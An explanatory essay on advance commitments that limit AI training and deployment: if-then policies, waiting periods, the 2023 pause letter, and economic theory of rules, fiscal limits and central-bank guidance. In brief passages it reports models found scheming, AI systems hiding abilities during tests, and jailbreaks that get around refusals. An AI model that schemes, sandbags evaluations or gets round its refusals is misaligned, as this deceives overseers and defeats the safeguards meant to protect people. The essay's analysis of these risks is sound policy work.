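# Committing in advance to limits and dates for AI deployment

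## Kinds of advance commitment and how they differ

An advance commitment is a public promise, made before the event it concerns, that restricts what the promiser may later do. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would postpone training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people.

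Developers and governments can commit in advance to a level of ability that AI systems may not pass without safeguards, to a date before which nobody may use a system for some purpose, or to a date on which a system takes over a task from people. In each case they give up some freedom to decide later, usually hoping to gain time to prepare or to persuade others to hold back as well.

### Basic terms

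A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

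Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment gives customers or the public access to the model, while internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and software, for instance to write code or run experiments. A rule about release doesn't restrict internal use, so a developer might use a model to help build its successor before any customer has seen it. This process, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei said in November that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to in the near future.

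A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, above all of whether it can do something dangerous.

### The parts of a commitment

A full description of a commitment covers who makes it, what it restricts, what triggers it, what ends it, who checks compliance and who may change it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains an unusually complete proposal. A legislature would set a minimum wait, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wants to use, it would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. This makes it hard to test one model and then use another. The wait would begin at filing, and until it ended the developer could use that checkpoint internally only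 for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

The proposal lets the developer keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If the wait also blocked further training, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused, allowing a larger jump once training resumed.

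Anthropic has adopted a simpler wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, Business Standard reported. The restriction does not cover other internal uses. Anthropic sets the length of the wait itself, and Amodei has said it may increase.

Governments as well as companies can make advance commitments. Amodei wants a law with a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Altman and Brockman look to an agreement among laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes this as the main difference between the two programmes. It adds that the OpenAI essay leaves open where the first limit would lie, who would verify it and what would follow a breach. States can also make commitments to one another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the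 Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers this route, through a negotiated international slowdown such as the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### Five kinds

Most commitments belong to one of five kinds, which differ mainly in what starts the restriction and what ends it.

| Kind | What starts it | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A model reaches a capability threshold | The named safeguards are in place | No release of a model that can coach a novice in making a weapon until users can no longer get that help from it |
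| Ban until a date | The announcement, as a rule | A calendar date | Anthropic's decision not to start pre-training its next model before January |
| Phased timetable | A series of dates, each with a stricter rule | Often nothing, since the last step is permanent | The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the production of ozone-depleting chemicals in steps |
| Waiting period | An event, such as the end of a training run | A fixed number of days | Anthropic's 14 days |
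| Date for a handover | A calendar date | Often nothing | The treaty of 1977 in which the United States promised Panama control of its canal from the end of 1999 |

An if-then commitment has no date, so the people who rely on it cannot tell whether it will bind next month or never. A ban until a set date ends on that date whether or not anyone has used the time well. People who make these commitments therefore tend to combine the kinds. Anthropic's January date is a minimum, because the company has said it will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not come far enough. Amodei's proposed law combines the waiting period with something close to an if-then rule, under which regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards do not match their capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve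 a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

A pause stops the restricted work, whereas a waiting period only slows the loop of self-improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Unlike the other kinds of commitment, which hold something back, a handover date commits the promiser to give a task or an authority to someone else. The recipient may not return it if the promiser later regrets the choice.

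### The six-month pause letter of 2023

The best-known request for a fixed stop is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

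No frontier developer stopped in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not describe this as a pause. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

The letter's request had gaps. It gave no way to tell whether a system in training was "more powerful than GPT-4", and it named nobody to check. It also gave no reason to think that six months would be enough to write and adopt the protocols. Most importantly, the laboratories had promised nothing beforehand. The letter asked them to give up work they had already planned, when each had reason to fear that the others would carry on.

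In 2026, the companies themselves revived the argument. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which its leaders say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The same month, Amodei asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. He still rejects the remedy proposed in 2023, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

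### The if-then commitment

The letter's six months would have ended in September 2023. That month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published the proposal that gave rise to AI developers' if-then commitments. It called on each developer to adopt a "responsible scaling policy" and offered sample language for one. The policy would state which observations about a model would make further scaling unsafe, and which protective measures would contain the danger. It would also state how the developer tests for early warning signs and whether it is prepared to pause if the protections are late. The proposal also said that outsiders should be able to see whether the developer follows the policy, and that changes to it should be made openly and without haste. Anthropic had published a policy of this type a few days earlier, and OpenAI followed in December.

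Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it for a wider public in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He took the name "if-then commitment" from another paper. The general form is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that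 reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

The example needs both conditions because each addresses a risk that the other leaves open. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even a refusal that no dialogue could break would do little to stop someone who stole the weights, since they could train the refusal away.

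Most of the difficulty lies in finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run it. Karnofsky goes through the substitutes:

- Researchers can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in.
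- They can let a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and build automatic tests from the transcripts.
- They can simply ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common method in 2024.

The questions are far easier than the task that matters, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be near the tripwire, but a good result is only weak evidence that a model is near it. These cheap tests therefore become less useful just as models become capable enough to worry about. Tests can also underrate a model if the tester does not know how to draw out its full ability, or overrate it if it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards due when tests suggest that the capability is close, before there is proof that a model has it.

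The safeguards need their own tests. A red team, preferably from outside the company, tries to make the model produce the dangerous behaviour, and the safeguards count as sufficient only if the team fails.

Much of the appeal is political. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can support the commitment because they expect it to bring in safeguards soon, and people who think the capability will never arrive can support it because they expect it to require little more than the tests. Security staff can also learn from the commitment what they must have ready and, if their company forecasts its own models' abilities, roughly by when. But Karnofsky does not claim that the method suits every risk. Harms that build up over many small incidents have no single threshold to guard, and no test will fully rule out that a model has a given ability. He also expected companies to break voluntary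 promises when large commercial opportunities were at stake, and wanted regulation to follow once companies had learned which tests and safeguards worked. Some regulation has followed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks, though according to Business Standard neither law limits how fast models may improve themselves.

The companies applied the formula differently. OpenAI's 2024 version barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any that scored above "high". Google DeepMind's 2024 version named thresholds but let the company choose safeguards case by case. At a summit in Seoul the same year, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

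*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects the criticisms researchers had made by then, many of them about loose wording. OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that two careful readers could apply differently to the same model. Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. Such gaps matter more than in an ordinary company policy because the developer that wrote the threshold also decides whether its model has crossed it. A British government department had recommended stricter thresholds, defined so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

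Even with perfect wording, anyone who drafts an advance commitment has to decide when to make it and how firmly. When OpenAI wrote its framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. About a year later, tests of GPT-4's successors found scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Pistillo notes that the framework had no category for it. Committing early gave OpenAI time to prepare, but it did so before it could know every risk it should prepare for. Karnofsky's primer allows for an escape clause, a term written in advance that says when the promiser may suspend or change the promise. In his version, a developer may stop complying if another actor that does not comply is close to building more capable models. Without such a clause, a careful company might have to stand by while a careless one overtakes it, but including one leaves competitors and the public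 unsure how much the company has promised.

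## Why decide early, and what it costs

Someone who decides later can still do what a good rule would have prescribed, or do something else if circumstances change. In a review of the case for rules in monetary policy, the economist Stanley Fischer explains that until 1977 this made deciding later seem at least as good as following any rule. Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for rules, which was that policymakers know too little about the size and timing of their policies' effects.

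### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave a reason for rules even when policymakers know the effects of their policies and want what the public wants. The plan that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society as a whole if nobody built houses. Suppose the government announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe it, they stay away, and the government can keep its promise without leaving any houses unprotected. But people can work out that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the expense. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees. A law against building houses there would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

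Governments do commit themselves with patents. Once a useful invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. Hardly anyone recommends this, because inventors would expect it and invent less.

The general argument needs only two periods. Write S for social welfare, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in each period, and g for the policy that the government sets in the second. By then x₁ lies in the past. The government adjusts g until a further small change would bring no gain, either directly or through x₂:

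∂S/∂g + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g) = 0

Someone choosing g at the outset would also count its effect on x₁, because people in the first period act on the policy they expect. The condition for the best plan therefore has an extra term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂g) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much early behaviour responds to the expected policy, and the bracket measures how much that behaviour affects welfare. If neither is zero, a government that reconsiders in the second period will generally depart from the best plan.

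The problem arises because nothing makes the later policymaker consider how people's expectations of the choice affected what they did earlier. Short-sightedness is not the cause, since Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem can also arise without a conflict of interest, even if all households have identical tastes.

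A regulator of AI could end up in the same position as the government with the flood plain. Suppose it says it will block any model that exceeds a capability threshold without certain safeguards. If developers expect it to back down once customers are waiting for a finished model, they have little reason to pay for safeguards early. The model then arrives without them, and by that point it is harder to block. If the developers had believed the threat, they would have built the safeguards, and the regulator would not have needed to block the model.

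### The inflation game

The standard case comes from monetary policy. Unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while and reduce the real value of government debt, but inflation itself is costly. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, write the policymaker's cost in each period as

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, a sets how steeply the cost of inflation rises, and b is the gain from each point of surprise.

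The policymaker takes expectations as given and raises inflation until the extra cost, aπ, equals the extra gain, b. The chosen rate is therefore b/a, whatever people expect. People can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a, and the surprise disappears. With a = 1 and b = 2, the possible outcomes are:

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker promises zero, people believe it, and the policymaker cheats | 0 | 2 | −2 |
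| The policymaker keeps a binding promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The policymaker is free to choose, and people know it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cheating gives the best result, but only if people are fooled, and they cannot be fooled regularly. A policymaker who stays free to cheat therefore ends up in the last row, with inflation and no benefit from it. A companion article, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), reaches this result for a policymaker who shares the public's aims. The result depends on some existing distortion in the economy, such as taxes that keep employment too low, because otherwise a surprise would bring no benefit.

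Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. Suppose that after a surprise, people expect the free-choice rate for one period and then trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period. Since the policymaker values the next period somewhat less than this one, the penalty is too small to sustain the promise. A promise of slightly positive inflation can last because the policymaker gains less by breaking it. If q is the weight on the next period, the gain equals the penalty at an inflation rate of (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). In the example that is about 0.1 when q is 0.9, and 0.67 when q is 0.5.

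A developer that makes voluntary promises about AI is like a policymaker with a low q if its managers think the next model will decide who wins the market, because it expects few later rounds in which lost trust would hurt it.

### What changes as a threshold nears

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker keeps the same aims, and only the situation changes. A developer's situation also changes as it approaches a capability threshold, in several ways that make a promise harder to keep.

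Money already spent is one reason to decide early. Imagine a model that costs 6 to train and would earn 10, but would also cost the company an expected 5 in accidents and lawsuits if released without better safeguards. Before training, the project would lose 1, so a promise never to release such a model costs the company nothing. If the company trains the model anyway, perhaps hoping for a safer one, the 6 is gone whatever it does next. Releasing the model would now gain the company 5, which it must give up to keep its promise. This is true even if the company correctly ignores the money it has already spent, and managers who hate to write off an investment will feel more pressure to release.

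The revenue also becomes more concrete as release approaches, since what was a forecast two years ahead may be a signed contract a month ahead. Some of the benefit comes before any sale. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted in August 2026 that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. A promise that covers internal use therefore means giving up some of that benefit as soon as training ends.

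A three-month delay matters little to a developer with a year's lead over its competitors, but a developer only two months ahead may lose first place. Fist and Khan also warn that competition could push companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of monitoring and control, which would leave the safeguards less ready when the threshold is reached.

Over the same months the developer learns more about the model. It may discover that the danger is smaller than it feared when it made the promise, or that the promised safeguard doesn't work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed its mind because of new evidence or because of money, and one that did so for money has a strong incentive to say it was because of the evidence.

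### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Promises made early can also be easier for several parties to agree on. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree on constitutional rules more easily than on particular decisions, because they don't know whether a long-lasting rule will help or hurt them. John Rawls later based a theory of justice on an extreme version of this idea, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in society.

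The same argument applies to two AI developers considering a limit on how fast the leader may deploy. Without the limit, the leader will earn 10 and the follower nothing. With it, the leader will earn 7 and the follower 4. If each developer thinks it has an even chance of leading, each expects to earn 5 without the limit and 5.5 with it, so both sign. Once the leader is known, it refuses to sign because it would earn 3 less.

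Whether the developers agree to the limit depends on how each judges its chances of leading. A developer that puts its chances at q expects 10q without the limit and 7q + 4(1 − q) with it, so it refuses if q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Two developers who each put their chances at 60 per cent will both refuse, although they can't both be right. Founders of AI companies are usually confident about their prospects, so the period in which this argument works may be short, or may already have passed for a company well ahead of the rest. Where the argument applies, it is a reason to settle the limit before anyone knows much about the models it will govern.

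### The case for waiting

When a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming, waiting has a value that economists call option value. Suppose deploying a model yields a benefit of 10 and does harm of either 2 or 30, for a net gain of 8 or a net loss of 20. If the chance of the severe harm is 20 per cent, deploying now is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4 on average. If a year's research will show which harm the model would do, waiting and then deploying only if the harm would be 2 is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, minus the benefit lost by going a year without the model. Waiting is better unless that loss exceeds 4.

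Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural areas, which nobody can restore afterwards. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it to companies. A company that can postpone an irreversible investment should demand more than a positive expected return before investing, because investing gives up the chance to learn more first.

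Whether option value favours early regulation depends on whether regulation or deployment is harder to reverse. People often use option value to argue for waiting until the risks are clear, because a bad rule is difficult to repeal. But a government can lift a ban on deployment, and a ban with an end date expires without being repealed, though patients who went without a treatment in the meantime do not get that time back. Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or a virus that someone has built with a model's help. When deployment cannot be undone, option value favours restraint, as it did for Arrow and Fisher's natural areas.

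Information may also come too late to use, a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

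AI risks fit the first half of the dilemma well. Nuclear regulators can quantify a plant's risk because they study a limited set of events, those that could damage the reactor core. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says nobody can yet do the same for AI-assisted weapons. It may be impossible to get solid evidence until systems that clearly pose the danger exist, and by then the danger may be large. He expects mature risk management to take decades if it develops as it did in other industries, so he doubts both proposals to halt AI until then and proposals to leave it unregulated in the meantime.

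He proposes instead to develop safety rules the way technology companies develop products, by publishing a rough version early, finding its flaws, and revising it often. He sees the developers' if-then commitments as such first versions. He thinks critics should worry less about the commitments' lack of rigour than about whether the companies revise them often enough and settle the open questions.

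Frequent revision weakens the protection against time inconsistency, because a company that can rewrite its policy at any time can do so the week before the policy would bind. In 2023 METR asked developers to change such policies openly and without haste, which would help somewhat. It would also help to fix revision dates in advance, or to give an outside body a say in any change that loosens a limit shortly before it applies.

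Fist and Khan suggest preparing for a slowdown now without yet deciding whether to have one. They report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have signed an open letter calling on the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They want the United States to begin with steps that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be overblown. Such steps preserve the option of a slowdown, but they don't settle who will decide to use it or under what pressure.

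### A worked example

We can add that pressure to the deployment example. Deployment still yields 10 and causes harm of 30 with probability p and 2 otherwise. The person who decides later knows which it will be, but counts only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because most of it falls on people outside the company. They therefore compare the 10 with a harm of 0.4 or 6, and deploy even when they know the full harm will be 30.

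Leaving the choice to this person is therefore worth 8(1 − p) − 20p to society. A ban is worth 0, so it is better once p exceeds 8/28, or about 0.286. At p = 0.3, for example, free choice is worth −0.4.

A conditional limit does much better. Suppose the rule allows deployment only if a test classes the model as safe, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both safe and dangerous models. At p = 0.3, society gains 0.7 × 0.9 × 8 = 5.04 from safe models that pass and loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6 from dangerous ones that pass, for a net gain of 4.44. A perfect test would give 5.6.

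| Probability of severe harm | Free choice later | Ban | Test that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.44 | 0 | 7.02 |
| 0.10 | 5.20 | 0 | 6.28 |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | 4.44 |
| 0.80 | −14.40 | 0 | −0.16 |

The test is the best of the three when p is between about 0.04 and 0.78. At lower values, the test holds back too many safe models, and at higher values, the harm from the few dangerous models that pass outweighs the benefits.

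The result also depends on how biased the decision-maker is. Someone who counted more than a third of the harm would not deploy the dangerous model, since a third of 30 is 10. Free choice would then be worth 8(1 − p), the same as a perfect test. Making the company liable for more of the harm might therefore achieve as much as a limit.

The example assumes everyone knows the numbers. For AI nobody knows p, and a ban beats free choice only if p is above 0.286. The size of the worst harm matters even more. If it were 300 instead of 30, a ban would beat free choice at any p above 0.027, and at p = 0.3 the 90 per cent test would give −3.66, worse than a ban. The example also leaves out rivals, who might deploy a similar model during a ban, and anything people do beforehand because they expect the rule. It assumes the test is free and the developer cannot influence its errors. It also treats the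 ban as permanent, although a government could lift it when better tests arrive.

Two further simplifications affect what kind of rule is best. The first is that the decision-maker can only deploy or not deploy, although in practice a developer can release a model to ten customers or to ten million. The second is that everyone obeys the rule.

### When a cap is the best rule

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study how much to commit in advance. Their main case is a person who wants to save for old age but knows they will be tempted to spend. They show that the same mathematics describes citizens writing a constitution for a government that tends to overspend.

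Citizens value public spending g and private consumption c according to θU(g) + W(c), where g and c together cannot exceed the country's resources. θ measures the need for public spending, which might be high in a recession. Only the government observes θ, and only after the constitution is in force. The government has a known bias toward spending, whose value it multiplies by 1/β, which is greater than 1. Citizens can forbid some levels of spending but cannot pay or fine the government. For AI, g could represent the scale on which a developer deploys a model, and c the safety that wider deployment uses up.

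The trade-off requires both the bias and the private information. Without the bias, citizens should leave the government free to choose. If they could observe and verify θ, they could write a rule that prescribes the right spending for each level of need. The test in the deployment example helped so much because it let the rule depend on most of what only the decision-maker had known.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a cap. When the need is near its maximum, a biased government asks for more spending than citizens would want even at the maximum, so citizens lose nothing by refusing, whatever the government knows. The best cap is lower than the amount citizens would want at the maximum. It equals the spending they would choose if they knew only that the need was high enough for the government to reach the cap.

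For example, suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. If the government overvalues spending by 10 per cent, the best cap binds in a quarter of cases, and the government chooses freely in the rest. If it overvalues spending by 25 per cent, the best cap binds in half of all cases. If it overvalues spending by 100 per cent, citizens should fix one level of spending for every circumstance.

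In this example the best rule is just a cap, but that isn't always true. A cap alone is best only if the probability density doesn't fall too steeply as need rises toward the level where the cap starts to bind. Formally, if F(θ) is the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) is its density, then F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must never decrease as θ rises in that range. Nearly every distribution satisfies this condition when the bias is small. Distributions with sharp peaks can violate it, and then citizens can do better by also forbidding some middle levels of spending. Sometimes the best rule also requires the government to waste resources if it chooses a particular option, so that only a government with the right level of need will choose it.

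AI may well be such a case if new models are either nearly harmless or very dangerous, with little in between. The need for restraint would then cluster around two levels, as in the deployment example. Amador and colleagues find that with only two levels of need, a rule can give the ideal result at both if the bias is weak. If the bias is moderate, the rule can still treat the two levels differently, but it must allow more spending than is ideal. If the bias is strong, the rule should treat both levels the same. A flat cap on deployment is therefore easiest to justify when the developer's bias is strong and nobody outside can check its claims about the model.

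### When enforcement is weak

That model made breaking the rule impossible, but in practice governments often break their own rules. Ninety-two countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and by the International Monetary Fund's count governments kept to the limits only about half of the time. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022), which reports these figures, again models a biased government with private information, but lets it break the limit and accept a penalty. The penalty hurts society as well as the government, and has a maximum size.

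The best rule is still a limit under conditions on the distribution of needs somewhat stricter than those of Amador and colleagues. If the maximum penalty is too weak to enforce the ideal limit, society should set a looser limit and impose the full penalty whenever it is broken. Halac and Yared show that graduated penalties do too much harm for the discipline they provide, because each penalty hurts society too.

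Some violations can be part of the best rule. When penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, society may do best with a limit tight enough to restrain the government in ordinary times, even though the government will break it in an emergency and be punished. This works much like an escape clause that carries a penalty. If emergencies become more likely, the limit should be looser, because punishments also harm society and would otherwise happen too often.

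Stronger penalties justify a tighter limit and make violations rarer, so a country that improves enforcement of its fiscal rules should tighten them at the same time. Tightening a limit without better enforcement may lead to more breaches, and a breach can outlast the emergency that caused it. After Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, the next administration continued to ignore it.

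Most AI developers' promises have no outside enforcer, so for a promise to hold, the developer must prefer keeping it to facing the consequences of breaking it. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) places the same condition on fiscal rules. If a breach would bring a developer only a few weeks of bad press, the strictest limit it can credibly announce may be a loose one, to be tightened when a law or contract increases the penalty for breaking it.

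## Choosing between a date and a capability level

Even a firm promise restrains nobody until its trigger occurs. That trigger can be a calendar date or a capability threshold, and the two fail in different ways.

Everyone can see when a date has arrived, and companies can plan around it. The European Union chose fixed dates for its AI Act. But choosing a date requires a forecast of when a dangerous ability will appear. If it appears sooner than expected, the limit starts too late, and if it appears later, people needlessly go without useful systems.

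A limit tied to a capability threshold starts when the ability appears, so it needs no forecast, but someone has to measure the ability, and that is usually the developer whom the limit would restrict. The developer can avoid triggering the limit by testing less thoroughly, stopping training just below the threshold, or adding the missing ability afterwards through tools that the test leaves out. Some AI systems may also hide their ability during tests. And since a model's abilities tend to improve together, one training run may take it past several thresholds that the developer had hoped to deal with one at a time.

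Dates work best when the restricted act is public. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, proposes a minimum gap between one laboratory's frontier releases. The gap would grow by perhaps two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. Outsiders could check compliance from the release dates, which are public even when the technical details are secret. The author accepts that the laboratories would still need a capability or compute threshold to decide which releases count. Without one, a laboratory could avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update.

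A date is much harder to check when the act happens in private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its postponed training run or will see the day training starts.

### Dates and thresholds in monetary policy

Central banks have tried both triggers, and economists have studied the results more closely than those of any other advance commitment.

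By the end of 2008 the United States Federal Reserve had cut its short-term interest rate almost to zero. It could still lower longer-term rates by telling people that the short-term rate would stay near zero for years, which economists call forward guidance. This guidance has the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because a promise of low rates helps during the slump, but the bank would rather raise rates once the economy recovers.

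In August 2011 the Fed said it expected to keep its rate near zero "at least through mid-2013". That day the yield on two-year government bonds fell about 0.1 percentage points and the yield on ten-year bonds fell about 0.2. The recovery was then weaker than expected, and the Fed moved the date to late 2014 and later to mid-2015.

A later date is ambiguous because it can be read as a commitment or as a forecast. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans, Fisher and Justiniano, 2012) calls a central bank's guidance "Odyssean" if it binds the bank and "Delphic" if it only forecasts what the bank will do. People who take a later date for raising interest rates as a forecast may conclude that the economy is in worse shape than they thought, and spend less. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo, Mengus and Mojon, 2019) reports signs of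 both readings. After the Fed began to name dates, professional forecasters came to agree closely about interest rates over the next one or two years but still disagreed about growth and inflation, apparently because the optimists took the dates as a promise and the pessimists took them as a forecast of a weak economy.

In December 2012 the Fed replaced the date with conditions. It said it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent and people's long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then 7.7 per cent, and the Fed described the new conditions as consistent with its old date of mid-2015. Unemployment fell much faster than that date implied. It had reached 6.7 per cent when the Fed dropped the threshold in March 2014, and it was below 6.5 per cent the next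 month. The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 per cent.

The Bank of England had a similar experience in less time. In August 2013 it said it would not consider raising its rate until unemployment, then 7.8 per cent, had fallen to 7 per cent, which it did not expect before 2016. By January 2014 the published figure was 7.1 per cent, and in February the Bank turned to a broader description of spare capacity in the economy. It did not raise its rate above the 2013 level until 2018.

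Both banks had used unemployment as a proxy for how far the economy was from full strength, which is harder to measure. In the United States unemployment fell partly because people left the labour force. In Britain employers took on staff while output per worker barely grew. Unemployment therefore reached the threshold before the economy had recovered as much as the threshold was supposed to indicate. Neither bank broke its word, since both had said that crossing the threshold would only lead them to consider raising rates. But the guidance ended just when people most wanted to know what would come next.

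*Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo, Hoffmann and Strasser, 2019) compares the two triggers in central banks' guidance about future interest rates. It measures how strongly bond yields in several countries respond to economic news, such as a surprising employment figure, while guidance is in force. News should move yields less if investors believe that interest rates will not change. Guidance generally had this effect when it was tied to a condition or a distant date, but guidance that named a date only a short time ahead made yields respond more strongly.

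They explain the odd result with a model in which investors learn from both the central bank and market prices, which pool what everyone knows. After the bank makes an announcement, investors rely less on their own information when they trade, so prices reveal less of that information. A sufficiently informative announcement makes up for this loss, but announcing a nearby date may not.

The comparison with AI is loose. Central banks do not control the statistical offices that measure unemployment, whereas AI developers mostly test their own models. A central bank can also correct a mistake at its next meeting, usually with only modest harm. Even with those advantages, both banks had to drop their thresholds in less than a year and a half, though each threshold was based on one well-understood number.

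### Turning a trend into a date

Anyone who wants to set a date for AI has to estimate how fast its abilities are growing. The most widely used estimate comes from METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR gives the model tasks, largely in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

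Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task by how long it takes a person, and the model may finish in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It gave three doubling times, depending on where the fit begins. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon grows over two years by a factor of 2 to the power 730/d. Suppose a legislature wants a limit to start when the horizon reaches a month of work, or 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's release, the three trends give:

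| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in two years | 320 minutes becomes | Horizon reaches one month of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times | 39 working weeks | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 6 working weeks | September 2027 |
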